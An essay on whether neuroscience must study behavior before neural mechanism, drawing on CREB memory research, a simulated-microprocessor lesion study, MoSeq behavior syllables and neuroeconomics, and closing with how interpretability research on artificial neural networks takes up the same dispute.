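His main example is CREB, a protein that helps control which genes a cell reads. *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* (Bickle, 2021) traces how biologists connected it to consolidation, the settling of a memory after learning. By 1984 researchers knew that drugs that stop an animal from making new proteins prevent long-term memory but leave learning and short-term memory intact. Cells make proteins by reading genes, so the next step was to find the molecules that turn the relevant genes on. In 1990 Pramod Dash and colleagues injected sea slug neurons with short pieces of DNA that trapped proteins like CREB. The neurons' connections could still strengthen briefly, but not for the long term.

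In 1994 Roussoudan Bourtchouladze and colleagues, working in Alcino Silva's laboratory, tested mice that lacked two forms of CREB. Compared with normal littermates, the mice did well on tests of initial learning and short-term memory but badly on long-term versions of the same tests. Because they did well at first, their later failure could not be explained by an inability to see, feel a shock or learn at all. Similarly, in slices of their hippocampus, electrical stimulation strengthened the connections between neurons normally at first, but the strengthening did not last as it should.

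These mice lacked the two forms of CREB in every cell, and several chemical pathways can activate CREB, so the experiment could not show which pathway mattered. In 1997 Ted Abel and colleagues targeted one that involves an enzyme called PKA. They gave mice extra copies of the gene for the part of PKA that restrains its activity, with a genetic switch that turned the gene on mostly in the forebrain. The mice learned to fear both a chamber and a tone. On the long-term test, they showed much less fear of the chamber than normal mice did, but just as much fear of the tone.

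Later experiments suggested that CREB also affects which neurons store a memory. In 2007 Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues used a virus to raise CREB levels in about 15 percent of neurons in the lateral amygdala, an area important for learned fear. They taught the mice to fear a tone, then looked for a molecule that marks neurons active during recall. Neurons with extra CREB were three to four times as likely as their neighbors to carry the mark. If the true figure was 3.5, that 15 percent of neurons made up about 38 percent of the cells active in the memory:

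0.15 × 3.5 / (0.15 × 3.5 + 0.85) ≈ 0.38

In 2009 Han, Josselyn and colleagues trained mice to fear a tone, then used a toxin to kill the neurons with extra CREB. The mice permanently lost their fear of the tone, whereas killing a similar number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect.

### From molecule to behavior in one step

Bickle agrees that changing CREB must also affect the neurons, circuits and brain regions between the molecules and the behavior, but he denies that the explanation has to mention them. In his words, "the molecular pathways within and between specific neurons suffice". As evidence, he points out that the researchers described CREB as a component of memory consolidation itself, without listing the steps in between. He admits that such evidence is not conclusive, because published papers are polished versions of what happened in the laboratory.

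A more basic problem with this evidence is that readers cannot tell from a paper's wording whether its results explain anything. For example, Abel and colleagues used a phrase from Krakauer and colleagues' list of filler verbs when they wrote that PKA "plays a role in" the consolidation of long-term memory.

The molecular account is also incomplete, because researchers do not agree on which effects of CREB make a memory last. One candidate is that extra receptors move to the connections between neurons, which would make the receiving neuron respond more strongly. But Bickle reports that nobody has shown that this movement depends on CREB.

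Even with the gap filled, the PKA result would be hard to explain without mentioning brain regions. The mice's fear of the chamber depended on the hippocampus, and their fear of the tone depended on the amygdala, where Abel and colleagues suspected the added gene was less active. Bickle could answer that "hippocampus" is just shorthand for where certain molecules are. But a researcher would still need to know what the hippocampus contributes to memory to see why the location matters.

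Bickle is also well known for arguing, in a 2016 paper, that neuroscience's revolutions have come from new experimental tools, such as genetically altered mice and optogenetics, and not from competition between theories. The history of CREB fits this well. Developmental biologists had learned to remove single genes from mice about a decade before anyone used the method to study memory. The mice in the 1994 experiment came from Günther Schütz, a molecular biologist interested in what CREB does in the liver, who happened to attend meetings at the institution where Silva had just set up his laboratory.

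But the new mice were informative only because psychologists had already distinguished short-term from long-term memory and devised tests for both. Krakauer and colleagues quote the microbiologist Carl Woese, who wrote that the road ahead is blocked without the right technology, and that without a guiding vision there is no road. The CREB researchers had the technology by luck, and their guiding vision came from nearly a century of work on memory consolidation.

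### Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a simulated computer chip because they could observe and alter every part of it, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, an early Atari game console. The simulation was based on the wiring of the chip's 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches), which another team had worked out from microscope photographs. For "behaviors", Jonas and Kording used ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

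Engineers already know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. Then it fetches the next instruction. A method that explained the chip would lead a researcher toward this description.

To imitate brain lesions, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. The results were as follows:

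| Effect of forcing the transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| Stopped all three games | 1,560 |
| Stopped two games | 200 |
| Stopped one game | 186 |
| Stopped no game | 1,565 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but this doesn't affect the argument. By the usual standard, each of the 186 transistors is necessary for only one behavior, so a researcher could claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor."

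A transistor can be necessary for only one of the games without being specialized for it, because the transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders. Suppose one transistor helps carry a digit when the chip adds 1 and 1 in binary. If Donkey Kong needs that sum before it can show its first picture and the other games do not, damaging the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong. The transistor's job is still to carry a digit, and a fourth game might need it too.

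The other methods did pick out real features of the chip. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of the patterns followed the chip's clock and one followed its switching between reading and writing memory. But a researcher could know about both signals without knowing what the chip was computing. Some results were also misleading. Several transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as a visual neuron might, although none of them was directly involved in setting it. A statistical test of influence between regions correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

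The lesion result is a problem for Bickle because the experiment used his method. Jonas and Kording intervened on the smallest parts, tracked what the whole system did, and obtained true causal claims that explained almost nothing. Bickle could fairly reply that the CREB researchers did much more than damage parts one by one. They followed a known chemical pathway and compared tasks that differed in a single respect, such as the delay before the test. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one mathematical operation. A good behavioral comparison is meant to isolate one operation in an animal, so this defense implies that the CREB research owes much of its success to the design of its behavioral tests.

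### Is the microprocessor a fair test?

A typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, neurons come in hundreds of types, and their activity is partly random. Jonas and Kording accept that we should be cautious about generalizing from chips to brains, but most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand.

The comparison could be unfair to neuroscience because a mammal seldom depends on a single neuron, whereas forcing a single transistor on stopped every game in 44 percent of cases. Neuroscientists therefore usually alter a whole region or cell type, which is more like disabling an entire adder. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling larger parts might show roughly where in the machine each function is, but they consider this only a first step toward understanding.

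Krakauer and colleagues use the study to support their argument, but they criticize its treatment of behavior. Nobody was playing the games, so by their definition the ten seconds of activity were only a stimulus response. They think an engineer should start with the play, including the objects on the screen, the score and the effects of the joystick, and then ask how the chip makes it possible. Without such a hypothesis, they think even a complete record of the chip's activity during a full game would not help. Jonas and Kording had themselves mentioned the lack of a player. Their simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play for long, and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for the controls.

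The criticism is correct, but it makes the study weaker evidence for the behavior-first argument. If the behavior was too limited to support an explanation, the experiment cannot show that interventions would also fail when researchers have good behavioral data. Watching people play probably would not have revealed how the chip works either. A careful observer could learn all the rules of Donkey Kong, but a chip with a different design could run a game with the same rules. Nothing on the screen would indicate that this one has registers or fetches one instruction at a time, so behavioral analysis alone would also have failed by Jonas and Kording's standard.

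Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes a different test. An artificial neural network has many simple units that add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, and it learns its abilities through training. Researchers can observe and alter every unit, as they can with the simulated chip. Nobody knows beforehand how a trained network solves its task. Lindsay sees this as an advantage because people who already know the answer may steer their analysis toward it.

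She would judge a method by whether it leads to a hypothesis that a new experiment then confirms. In her example, a network identifies handwritten digits in noisy images. An analysis might suggest that some patterns of activity represent the noise and others the digit. If so, removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate. This intervention is good evidence for the explanation because the explanation predicted its effect. Forcing thousands of transistors on to see which games stop involves no such prediction.

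### Many circuits for one rhythm

A researcher who fully explained a circuit in one animal might still be wrong about the same circuit in another. Crabs and lobsters have a small group of neurons that move part of the stomach in a steady, three-part rhythm. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a simplified version of this circuit with three model neurons. They tested more than 20 million combinations of the neurons' electrical properties and connection strengths. Roughly 450,000 of these (about 2 percent) produced a rhythm like the one in real animals. Some of these circuits had almost identical rhythms even though their neurons and connections were very different, which is known as degeneracy.

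A toy example shows why degeneracy complicates both measurement and intervention. Suppose a rhythm depends on two connections with strengths *a* and *b*, and is normal whenever *a* × *b* is between 6 and 10. The strengths are 2 and 4 in one animal and 8 and 1 in another. Both products are 8, so the rhythms match. But the average strengths, 5 and 2.5, have a product of 12.5, so a model built from them would not produce a normal rhythm. Now suppose an experimenter weakens the first connection by 1 in both animals. The product falls to 4 in the first animal, which loses its normal rhythm, but only to 7 in the second, which keeps it. The same intervention would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the rhythm needs that connection at full strength.

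Krakauer and colleagues conclude from degeneracy that a single circuit is at best one example and does not reveal a general design principle. This is a good reason to study more than one circuit, but not to study behavior instead. About 98 percent of the simulated circuits failed, so researchers can ask what the successful ones have in common. In the toy example, they share the same product of the two strengths. Researchers could not discover this from the rhythm alone, because it is the same in both animals.

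Degeneracy is less of a problem for Bickle than for people who study circuits. CREB and proteins like it are important for lasting changes in the connections between neurons in both sea slugs and mice, whose nervous systems are very different. But the more widely a molecular fact applies, the less it can explain about any one species. If both animals have CREB, the protein cannot explain why a mouse can learn the location of a hidden platform and a sea slug cannot.

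### Mechanisms within mechanisms

The philosophers Carl Craver and William Bechtel defend a position between Bickle's and a purely psychological one. They think researchers explain a behavior by describing how the parts of its mechanism work together, and that those parts have mechanisms of their own. When a rat finds its way through a maze, its hippocampus forms a map. The map depends on neurons whose connections strengthen, and the strengthening depends on molecules such as CREB. On this view, CREB directly helps to explain how the connections strengthen, and it helps to explain the rat's behavior only through the steps in between.

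Bickle reports objections to his view from Bechtel and Craver. Bechtel warns that researchers who skip the intermediate steps will give too much credit to whichever part they studied. Geneticists made this mistake when they found a gene that affected a trait and thought they had explained the trait, although many other genes and the environment also contributed. Craver argues that researchers need the higher levels to tell which of the many molecular events in a brain are relevant to a particular ability.

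In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver also proposed a test for whether something is part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and setting the whole to work should change what the part does. Many transistors in the game chip would pass, because damaging one can stop Donkey Kong and running Donkey Kong makes it switch on and off. But a list of these transistors would leave out the cycle of fetching and decoding, so the test can identify parts but cannot replace an account of how they work together. Craver and Bechtel also require that account, so the chip study is a problem for Bickle but not for them.

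Research that grew out of the CREB experiments also supports the middle position. Neurons with more CREB are easier to excite, and neurons that have just stored a memory stay more excitable for some hours. Two memories formed a few hours apart should therefore share many neurons. In 2016 Denise Cai, Silva and colleagues tested how this affects behavior. Mice that had explored two chambers five hours apart and then received a shock in the second also froze in the first. They were much less afraid of a chamber they had explored a week earlier. This line of research began with molecules and succeeded, but the explanation it reached is that the two memories share neurons, which is a fact about groups of cells. Bickle's formula refers to "specific neurons" and so already allows for such facts, which makes his position harder to distinguish from Craver's and Bechtel's than he suggests.

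Bickle has since become less interested in the dispute. In 2021 he wrote that neuroscience has room for both approaches and that its researchers need not agree on one. Bickle (2022) then proposed a "levels-less" picture of the organism, partly hoping to avoid the argument over reduction. Dropping the word "level" might clear up some confusion, but researchers would still have to decide how much detail about the organization of the parts to include in an explanation.

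### What a causal result can explain

The answer depends partly on the question. The lack of CREB is a large part of why the mice in the 1994 experiment formed short-term memories but not lasting ones. But CREB explains almost nothing about how a mouse works out where a hidden platform is, because the mouse could follow the same procedure whatever molecules stored the result. The claim about explanation concerns how an animal produces a behavior, and there it is correct, because an experimenter can switch a behavior on and off without knowing this.

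Krakauer and colleagues make a similar point about a child whose chess pieces are too heavy to lift. Giving her lighter pieces solves her problem, but nobody learns anything about chess from it. Many useful medical treatments may also solve a problem without explaining it, and a doctor has no reason to reject them for that.

The comparison is less convincing as an argument that behavioral work provides the understanding and interventions only test causes. Unlike the rules of chess, which do not depend on what the pieces are made of, some of the rules of memory depend on neurons. A behavioral experiment could show that mice link two experiences from the same afternoon, but not that they do so because the cells active during the first are still excitable when the second begins.

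## Can behavior and mechanism be studied together from the start?

Researchers needed both a fact about excitable neurons and a test of what mice feared to explain why they link two experiences from the same afternoon. Results like this suggest another reply to the behavior-first argument, that neither kind of work needs to come first. The best-known version of this idea is in the philosopher Patricia Churchland's 1986 book *Neurophilosophy*, published some thirty years before the 2017 paper. She argued that psychology and neuroscience should "co-evolve", each correcting the other's theories. Many philosophers at the time thought psychologists could ignore the brain, much as a programmer can ignore a computer's wiring.

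Research on memory is an example of this kind of correction. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing much of his hippocampus on both sides. Afterward Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., could hold a conversation but soon forgot that it had happened. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while watching his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he never remembered having tried it before. The injury had exposed a division between remembering events and acquiring skills. Psychologists then looked for the same division in healthy people, and neuroscientists investigated which brain structures support skills.

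The case supports Churchland's account of how theories improve. It is weaker evidence on whether the two kinds of work should begin together, because Milner found the division with a pencil, paper and a mirror. She needed a patient with an unusual brain, but she didn't need to record from his neurons.

### Human and animal research

David Badre, Michael Frank and Christopher Moore, all then at Brown University, proposed an "interactionist" neuroscience mainly in response to the gap between research on humans and on other animals, so it bears only partly on the dispute over behavior and mechanism. But that gap overlaps with the one between studying behavior and studying mechanism. Experimenters can give people complicated tasks but can rarely record from their individual neurons, while in mice they can control single cell types but have to use simpler tasks.

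Brown University's *Interactionism* (2024), a set of training slides, recommends using identical methods in animals and humans and training people who understand both kinds of research. It calls computation the "common tongue" because a model built from animal data can help explain a signal measured in humans.

Moore's later work shows what this approach can achieve. In 2017 Hyeyoung Shin, Moore and colleagues studied short bursts of a brain rhythm called beta in the area of cortex that handles touch. Both people and mice were more likely to miss a faint touch if more bursts had occurred just before it. The researchers could compare the species directly because both were doing nearly the same task. The approach worked here partly because detecting a touch is simple and psychologists had studied it for over a century. It is harder to apply to abilities that only humans have.

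### Dividing mouse movement into units

A more ambitious proposal is to measure natural behavior and neural activity at the same time and in equal detail. Neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce natural behavior, has long had part of this aim. Beetz (2024), in *A perspective on neuroethology*, contrasts its naturalistic experiments, some of them outdoors, with the tightly controlled ones that systems neuroscientists prefer. In 2019 Sandeep Robert Datta and colleagues called for a "computational neuroethology" that would add automatic video analysis and large-scale recording. The field has since broadened, and Daou and Caputi (2026), in *Computational neuroethology*, describe its goal as connecting neural mechanisms to behavior with quantitative models that treat the animal, its body and its surroundings together.

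The best-known method is MoSeq, short for Motion Sequencing, which Alexander Wiltschko, Datta and colleagues introduced in 2015. A depth camera above an arena measures the shape of a mouse's body about 30 times a second. Software reduces each frame to a short list of numbers, **x**ₜ, that describes the mouse's pose at time *t*. It then looks for a set of recurring movements, which the researchers call syllables. Each syllable *k* is a rule that predicts the next pose from the ones before it. In its simplest form the rule is

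**x**ₜ = *A*ₖ**x**ₜ₋₁ + **b**ₖ + noise

where *A*ₖ and **b**ₖ are numbers that the software estimates from the video.

Suppose the camera measured only the height of the mouse's back in centimeters. One rule might be *h*ₜ = 0.8*h*ₜ₋₁ + 2. From a height of 5 cm, it predicts 6, 6.8 and 7.4 cm over the next three frames, which describes a mouse rearing up. Another rule, *h*ₜ = 0.8*h*ₜ₋₁ + 0.6, predicts 4.6, 4.3 and 4.0 cm, which describes a mouse crouching. If the heights in the video are 5.9, 6.9 and 7.3 cm, the first rule fits much better. The software has to work out the rules and assign frames to them at the same time. It also estimates how likely each syllable is to follow another.

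Researchers don't give the software a definition of rearing, but they do influence how long a syllable lasts. If a syllable has a probability *s* of continuing from one frame to the next, its average length is 1/(1 − *s*) frames. With *s* = 0.9, that is 10 frames, or a third of a second. Researchers adjust a setting that controls this probability until the syllables are about as long as the stretches between abrupt changes in the mouse's pose.

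Wiltschko and colleagues found that mice exposed to a fox odor mostly used the same syllables as before, but in different proportions and in a different order. On this analysis, the mice had rearranged an existing repertoire, though an observer might have said that the odor produced a new behavior.

Krakauer and colleagues were skeptical of this kind of work, writing that machine learning applied to huge, blindly collected datasets would not explain what a behavior is for, how it develops or how it evolved. They cited a 2014 paper by David Anderson and Pietro Perona, who both later co-wrote the 2019 call with Datta. The objection is right about function, since a list of syllables doesn't show why a mouse rears. It is weaker as a reason to avoid the method, because knowing exactly when mice rear would help a researcher find out why they do it.

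The units also depend on the equipment. According to *Q&A: Understanding the composition of behavior* (2019), a guide to MoSeq, the camera captures only the top two-thirds of the mouse's body and misses many aspects of what it does. The number of syllables varies too. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (2025) reports 89 syllables, and the researchers analyzed the 62 that appeared at least five times in every session. In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* (2025), the researchers divided the movements into 100 syllables and kept the 58 that covered 90 percent of the frames. The two studies used different mice, experiments and cutoffs, so neither figure is the number of movements a mouse has.

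Researchers who study animal calls have a similar problem, which *Toward a Computational Neuroethology of Vocal Communication* (2021) compares to building a system that discovers the words of a language from speech alone. An algorithm can propose where one unit ends and the next begins, but the animal may divide its calls differently.

### Testing the units against the striatum

Neural recordings are one way to check whether the syllables correspond to anything in the mouse's brain. In 2018 Jeffrey Markowitz, Datta and colleagues recorded from the dorsolateral striatum, which receives signals from the cortex and helps select actions. It has two main output pathways. On the traditional account, the direct pathway promotes movement and the indirect pathway suppresses it. The team made neurons in each pathway glow when they were active, and filmed the mice from above as they wandered around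 an arena with no task to perform.

They lined up the neural activity with the moments when MoSeq detected a new syllable and found that activity in both pathways changed at these boundaries. The pattern of activity also carried information about which syllable the mouse was performing and about the order of the sequence. Activity in the two pathways became less alike for brief periods, and the difference helped distinguish one syllable from another.

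The researchers also damaged the striatum in other mice to find out whether it uses this information. These mice could still perform most of the syllables, but they no longer put them together normally, whether they were exploring or smelling the fox odor. The striatum therefore seems to help arrange syllables into sequences and to be less important for the movements themselves.

The software found the syllables without using any neural data, which makes their match with neural activity more convincing. The match still does not prove that the brain uses these exact units. Much of the striatum's activity varies with movement, so many sensible ways of dividing up the video would match it to some extent. The fairest test would be to compare how well several divisions of the same video fit the recordings, which a researcher could not do with the video alone.

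Later experiments relied on measuring behavior and neural activity at the same time. In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (2023), researchers adapted MoSeq to recognize syllables while a mouse was still performing them. They found that dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum rose and fell as the mice moved, even without rewards. When they used light to release dopamine each time a mouse performed a chosen syllable, the mouse began to use that syllable more often. This required identifying the behavior and stimulating the brain in the same session.

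Varin, Cornil and colleagues (2023), in *The respective activation and silencing of striatal direct and indirect pathway neurons*, found that neurons in the direct pathway represented a behavior by becoming active, while those in the indirect pathway represented it by falling silent. These patterns remained stable for weeks. The result refines the traditional account, and it came from watching mice explore freely.

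MoSeq is an odd example of studying behavior and mechanism together from the start, because Wiltschko and colleagues derived the syllables from video in 2015 and the striatal recordings came three years later. This is the order Krakauer and colleagues recommend, although they would have begun with a theory of the animal's task rather than an algorithm.

### Movements nobody asked for

The best reason to record behavior and neural activity simultaneously is that movements unrelated to the task can account for much of the neural activity. In 2019 Simon Musall, Anne Churchland and colleagues imaged the cortex of mice that had learned to report where a light or sound came from by licking one of two spouts. The mice also moved their whiskers, faces and hind legs, which the task did not require. These extra movements accounted for more of the moment-to-moment activity across the cortex than the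 task did, even in expert animals. Neurons that looked alike when the researchers averaged their activity over many trials often reflected very different mixtures of movement and decision-making.

The same year, Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues reported recordings from more than 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice that had no task. Much of what had seemed to be random background activity followed the mouse's facial movements. They found similar signals across the forebrain.

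In such studies, the usual measure is the share of variance explained, which is how much of the rise and fall in a neuron's activity a set of variables can predict. The shares need careful reading because variables overlap. Suppose that task events alone predict 20 percent of a neuron's variance, movements alone predict 40 percent, and the two together predict 45 percent. Then

- movements add 45 − 20 = 25 percent that task events cannot predict,
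- task events add 45 − 40 = 5 percent that movements cannot predict, and
- the remaining 15 percent could belong to either.

The overlap arises because a mouse may twitch its whiskers whenever it is about to decide. An experimenter who did not film the mouse would attribute the whole 20 percent to the decision, when the decision may account for as little as 5 percent.

To see which fidget went with which neural activity, an experimenter has to film the mouse during the same trial as the neural recording. Video from a separate session would not show this, because an experimenter can repeat a tone exactly but can't make a mouse fidget the same way twice. Even within the same trial, the match is only a correlation, and general alertness could affect both the fidgeting and the neural activity.

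The movement signals need not confuse the mouse. Treviño, Arias-Carrión and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroscience of Behavior*, point out that signals about behavior and stimuli are often separate in neural populations. Suppose that a stimulus raises the activity of two neurons by *s*, while a movement raises the first by *m* and lowers the second by *m*. When both occur together, the neurons' activities change by *s* + *m* and *s* − *m*. The sum of these changes is 2*s*, which depends only on the stimulus, and the difference is 2*m*, which depends only on the movement. Another brain area could use either one, but an experimenter who recorded only the first neuron could not tell how much of its change came from the stimulus and how much from the movement.

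In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of many research groups, published a map of neural activity across 279 brain areas. Twelve laboratories recorded 621,733 neurons in 139 mice while the mice turned a small wheel to move a striped patch on a screen. Information about the patch appeared first in visual areas and then spread to a limited set of others. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. A laboratory that recorded from only one of these areas could easily have concluded that mice plan their movements there.

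### When two models fit the same choices

Simultaneous recording might also settle disputes that behavior leaves open, though economists and neuroscientists have argued for two decades about whether neural data can do this. In "The Case for Mindless Economics", Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that economic theories make claims about what people choose, not about their brains, so neural data can neither confirm nor refute them.

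Clithero, Tankersley and Huettel (2008), in *Foundations of Neuroeconomics*, call this the argument from "Behavioral Sufficiency". In their example, two shoppers can buy the same sale item for different motives, one because the discount is tempting and the other to avoid regretting a missed bargain.

A little algebra shows why choices alone may not separate them. Suppose an item is worth *v* to a shopper and normally costs *p*, but the shop has reduced it by *d*. Let *t* be the pleasure of getting a bargain and *r* the regret of missing one, both per dollar of discount. Buying the item is worth *v* − (*p* − *d*) + *td*, while leaving it is worth −*rd*. The difference is

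*v* − *p* + *d* + (*t* + *r*)*d*

The difference between buying and not buying depends on *t* and *r* only through their sum. If shoes worth $75 to the shopper are marked down from $100 to $80, and *t* + *r* is 0.5, the difference is 75 − 100 + 20 + 10 = $5. The shopper therefore buys them whether the whole 0.5 comes from temptation or from regret, and changing the price or the discount would not show which it is.

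A different behavioral experiment could separate regret from temptation. If the shop promises to keep the offer open for another week, a shopper who leaves without the shoes has nothing to regret yet, but the discount is just as tempting. Clithero and colleagues agree that behavioral data could in principle refute any economic model. They argue only that nobody can run every experiment. Ten emotional states, for instance, form 45 pairs that might interact. They think neural evidence can suggest which experiments to run first, and they recommend studying behavior, then the brain, then behavior again.

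This defense of neural data as a guide is sensible, but it depends on how well brain activity distinguishes emotions. Clithero and colleagues cite research that links disgust, pain and fear to different parts of the brain. In 2012, however, Kristen Lindquist and colleagues reviewed many imaging studies and found little evidence that each emotion has its own region. If they are right, a scan may be a poor guide to whether someone feels temptation or regret. Clithero and colleagues acknowledge that many brain regions are not specific enough to support strong conclusions, and that researchers still have to ask people whether they feel sad.

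Psychology has a better example of using neural data to choose between models. Suppose someone has to decide whether an unfamiliar animal is a bird. One theory is that they compare it with each bird they remember, and another is that they compare it with an average bird. Both theories predict people's choices well in many experiments, but they describe different mental processes. An animal that closely resembles one remembered bird but not the average one should produce a strong match on the first theory and a weaker match on the second, even if both predict the answer "bird". In 2013 Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Bradley Love calculated these matches for people who were sorting objects in a brain scanner. The patterns of brain activity fitted the theory of individual memories better.

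Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that an economist does not need to choose between models that predict the same purchases. That is reasonable if the only goal is to predict purchases. Someone who wants to know how people make their choices has a reason to use the scanner, but psychologists had to develop both theories from behavior before anyone could use it to decide between them.

### The case for behavioral research on its own

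Yael Niv, a Princeton neuroscientist whom Krakauer and colleagues thank for comments on their paper, thinks the field still underrates behavioral experiments. In *The primacy of behavioral research for understanding the brain* (2021), she argues that a well-designed behavioral experiment can constrain theories of mechanism more tightly than many difficult and expensive neural studies. She accuses funders and journals of putting neural data "on a pedestal". The Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*, a response to the 2017 paper, makes a similar complaint about the BRAIN Initiative, a large American research program focused on new technology, cells and circuits.

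An experiment by Anne Collins and Michael Frank, one of the interactionists, shows how behavior alone can constrain a theory of mechanism. In 2012 they had people learn by trial and error which key to press for each of several pictures. In a simple model of reward learning, each correct response moves the value of that key a fraction *α* of the way toward 1. After *n* correct responses, the value is

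*V*ₙ = 1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ

In the simple model, if the learning rate *α* is 0.3, the value after three correct responses is 0.66, whether the person is learning two pictures or six. But people learned more slowly when there were more pictures. Collins and Frank concluded that people also hold recent answers in working memory, which works well for a few pictures and poorly for many. Anyone who had scanned these people's brains and assumed the simple model would have looked for the wrong learning signal.

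Treviño and colleagues mention another case, the stepping movements that newborn babies make when someone holds them upright. Babies stop making these movements after a few months, but start again when water supports their weight. This suggests that they stopped because their legs had become too heavy, not because the maturing brain suppressed the movement, as one might naturally assume. Brain recordings would probably have delayed this discovery, because so much changes in a developing brain that some change was bound to coincide with the end of stepping.

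These examples support Niv's claim that behavioral research alone can answer some questions about mechanism. They don't justify ranking it above neural research in general, because no behavioral experiment could have shown that signals about movement reach nearly every part of a mouse's brain.

### Time, money and the range of tasks

Supporters of joint study usually accept that neural results need behavioral concepts. Treviño and colleagues, for instance, write that neural activity "gains meaning only through detailed behavioral models". Supporters disagree with the behavior-first argument mainly about timing, and even that disagreement is small, because the 2017 paper allows behavioral and neural work to inform each other in a loop.

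One of the four cases in that paper reads like a history of such a loop. Weakly electric fish sense objects in the dark by detecting distortions in an electric field that they produce. If two fish produce fields at the same frequency, both change frequency to avoid jamming each other. In 1963 Akira Watanabe and Kimihisa Takeda produced this response in the laboratory by playing a fish's own signal back to it at a slightly different frequency. Walter Heiligenberg later traced the circuit from the senses to the muscles. For years researchers continued to apply electrical signals to the whole fish, until detailed tracking of fish hunting prey showed that prey distort only a small part of the field. When researchers imitated these local distortions, they discovered a filter in the hindbrain that treats local signals differently from those that reach the whole fish.

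Krakauer and colleagues use the story to show that careful behavioral work was missing. But they concede that Watanabe and Takeda may have found only a stimulus response, so the story shows equally well that a useful neural research program can begin with a response whose role in the animal's life is uncertain. The fish researchers needed to return to behavior after the first recordings, and they could not have learned when to do so from a rule about what to do first.

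But doing both at once takes a lot of money and time. Clithero and colleagues note that behavioral researchers can test hundreds of people cheaply, whereas a brain scanner requires a large investment and prevents people from moving about, talking or meeting face to face. The International Brain Laboratory began in 2017 and took eight years to publish its map for a single task. It first had to make sure that mice in different laboratories learned the task in the same way, and in 2021 it published behavioral data from 140 mice in seven laboratories. If the task had turned out to be a poor way to study decisions, most of the later recordings would have been much less useful.

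The risk is greatest when researchers have to keep the same task for years of recording, so a long period of purely behavioral work makes most sense in those cases. A laboratory that films freely moving mice has less reason to wait before recording from neurons, because it can reanalyze the same video when someone thinks of a better way to divide up the movements.

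## What changes when the system is an artificial neural network?

The International Brain Laboratory's map took years, but researchers can record every unit in an artificial neural network while it performs a task, often within seconds. One reason to study behavior first was to avoid wasting expensive recordings, so the argument for doing so may be weaker for networks than for brains.

Interpretability research explains what an artificial neural network does by examining its internal activity and weights. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes it as, in a sense, "an ideal neuroscience", because researchers can measure and alter everything in the network without slow biological experiments.

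### Reading and changing a network

A unit in a network multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds the results. If it receives 3 and 1 through weights of 2 and −1, the total is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The numbers 3, 1 and 5 are activations, which change with the input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. A language model is a large network that developers first train to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text.

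A feature is something about the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture or a mention of France in a sentence. Researchers also use the word for the internal pattern that represents it, often a combination of activations across many units, which they call a direction. To look for such a pattern, they can train a probe, a simple program that predicts from the activations alone whether a sentence mentions France.

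Activation patching tests whether activations affect the output. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher copies some activations from the Italy run into the France run. If the answer changes to "Rome", the copied activations influence which capital the model names. In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the activations. Mineault and colleagues give the example of Golden Gate Claude, a version of the language model Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge because its developers had strengthened its internal feature for the bridge.

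### How interpretability researchers took up the dispute

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, compare Krakauer's position with Buzsáki's and ask what interpretability can learn from the disagreement. They are not neutral, since two of the four, Adolfi and Poeppel, also wrote the 2020 reply to Buzsáki. They criticize a proposal by Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, to study networks "without a priori theories" by examining the smallest parts and working upward. They argue that a researcher always has to choose which parts to examine and which inputs to try, and that nobody can test an unstated assumption. But they think both sides in neuroscience promised too much, and they recommend doing both kinds of research at once.

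Their framework adds a level to Marr's three, which they illustrate with the recall of facts. The computational level defines the task, which is to supply a fact's attribute, such as Paris, given its subject, France, and its relation, capital. The algorithmic level describes how the model might do this. It might raise the score of every word associated with the subject or the relation, then choose the word with the highest total. If "France" adds 3 points each to "Paris" and "wine", and "capital" adds 2 each to "Paris" and "Rome", then "Paris" wins with 5. The added level lists the basic operations that the algorithm needs, such as a memory that detects "France" and supplies words associated with it. At the implementation level, researchers identify the network layers that contain this memory.

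Vilas and colleagues ask researchers to state a hypothesis at each level and to revise the others whenever one changes. They also call for severe tests, which a false hypothesis would probably fail. For example, a prediction that would also hold for an untrained network is a poor test. The explanation should hold for the prompts that ordinary users type, and researchers should check whether it extends to other kinds of facts and other models.

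This framework keeps the claim about interpretation but drops most of the claim about order. The example helps explain why, since Vilas and colleagues adapted the scoring algorithm from a 2023 study by Bilal Chughtai and colleagues, who had found the algorithm by looking inside language models.

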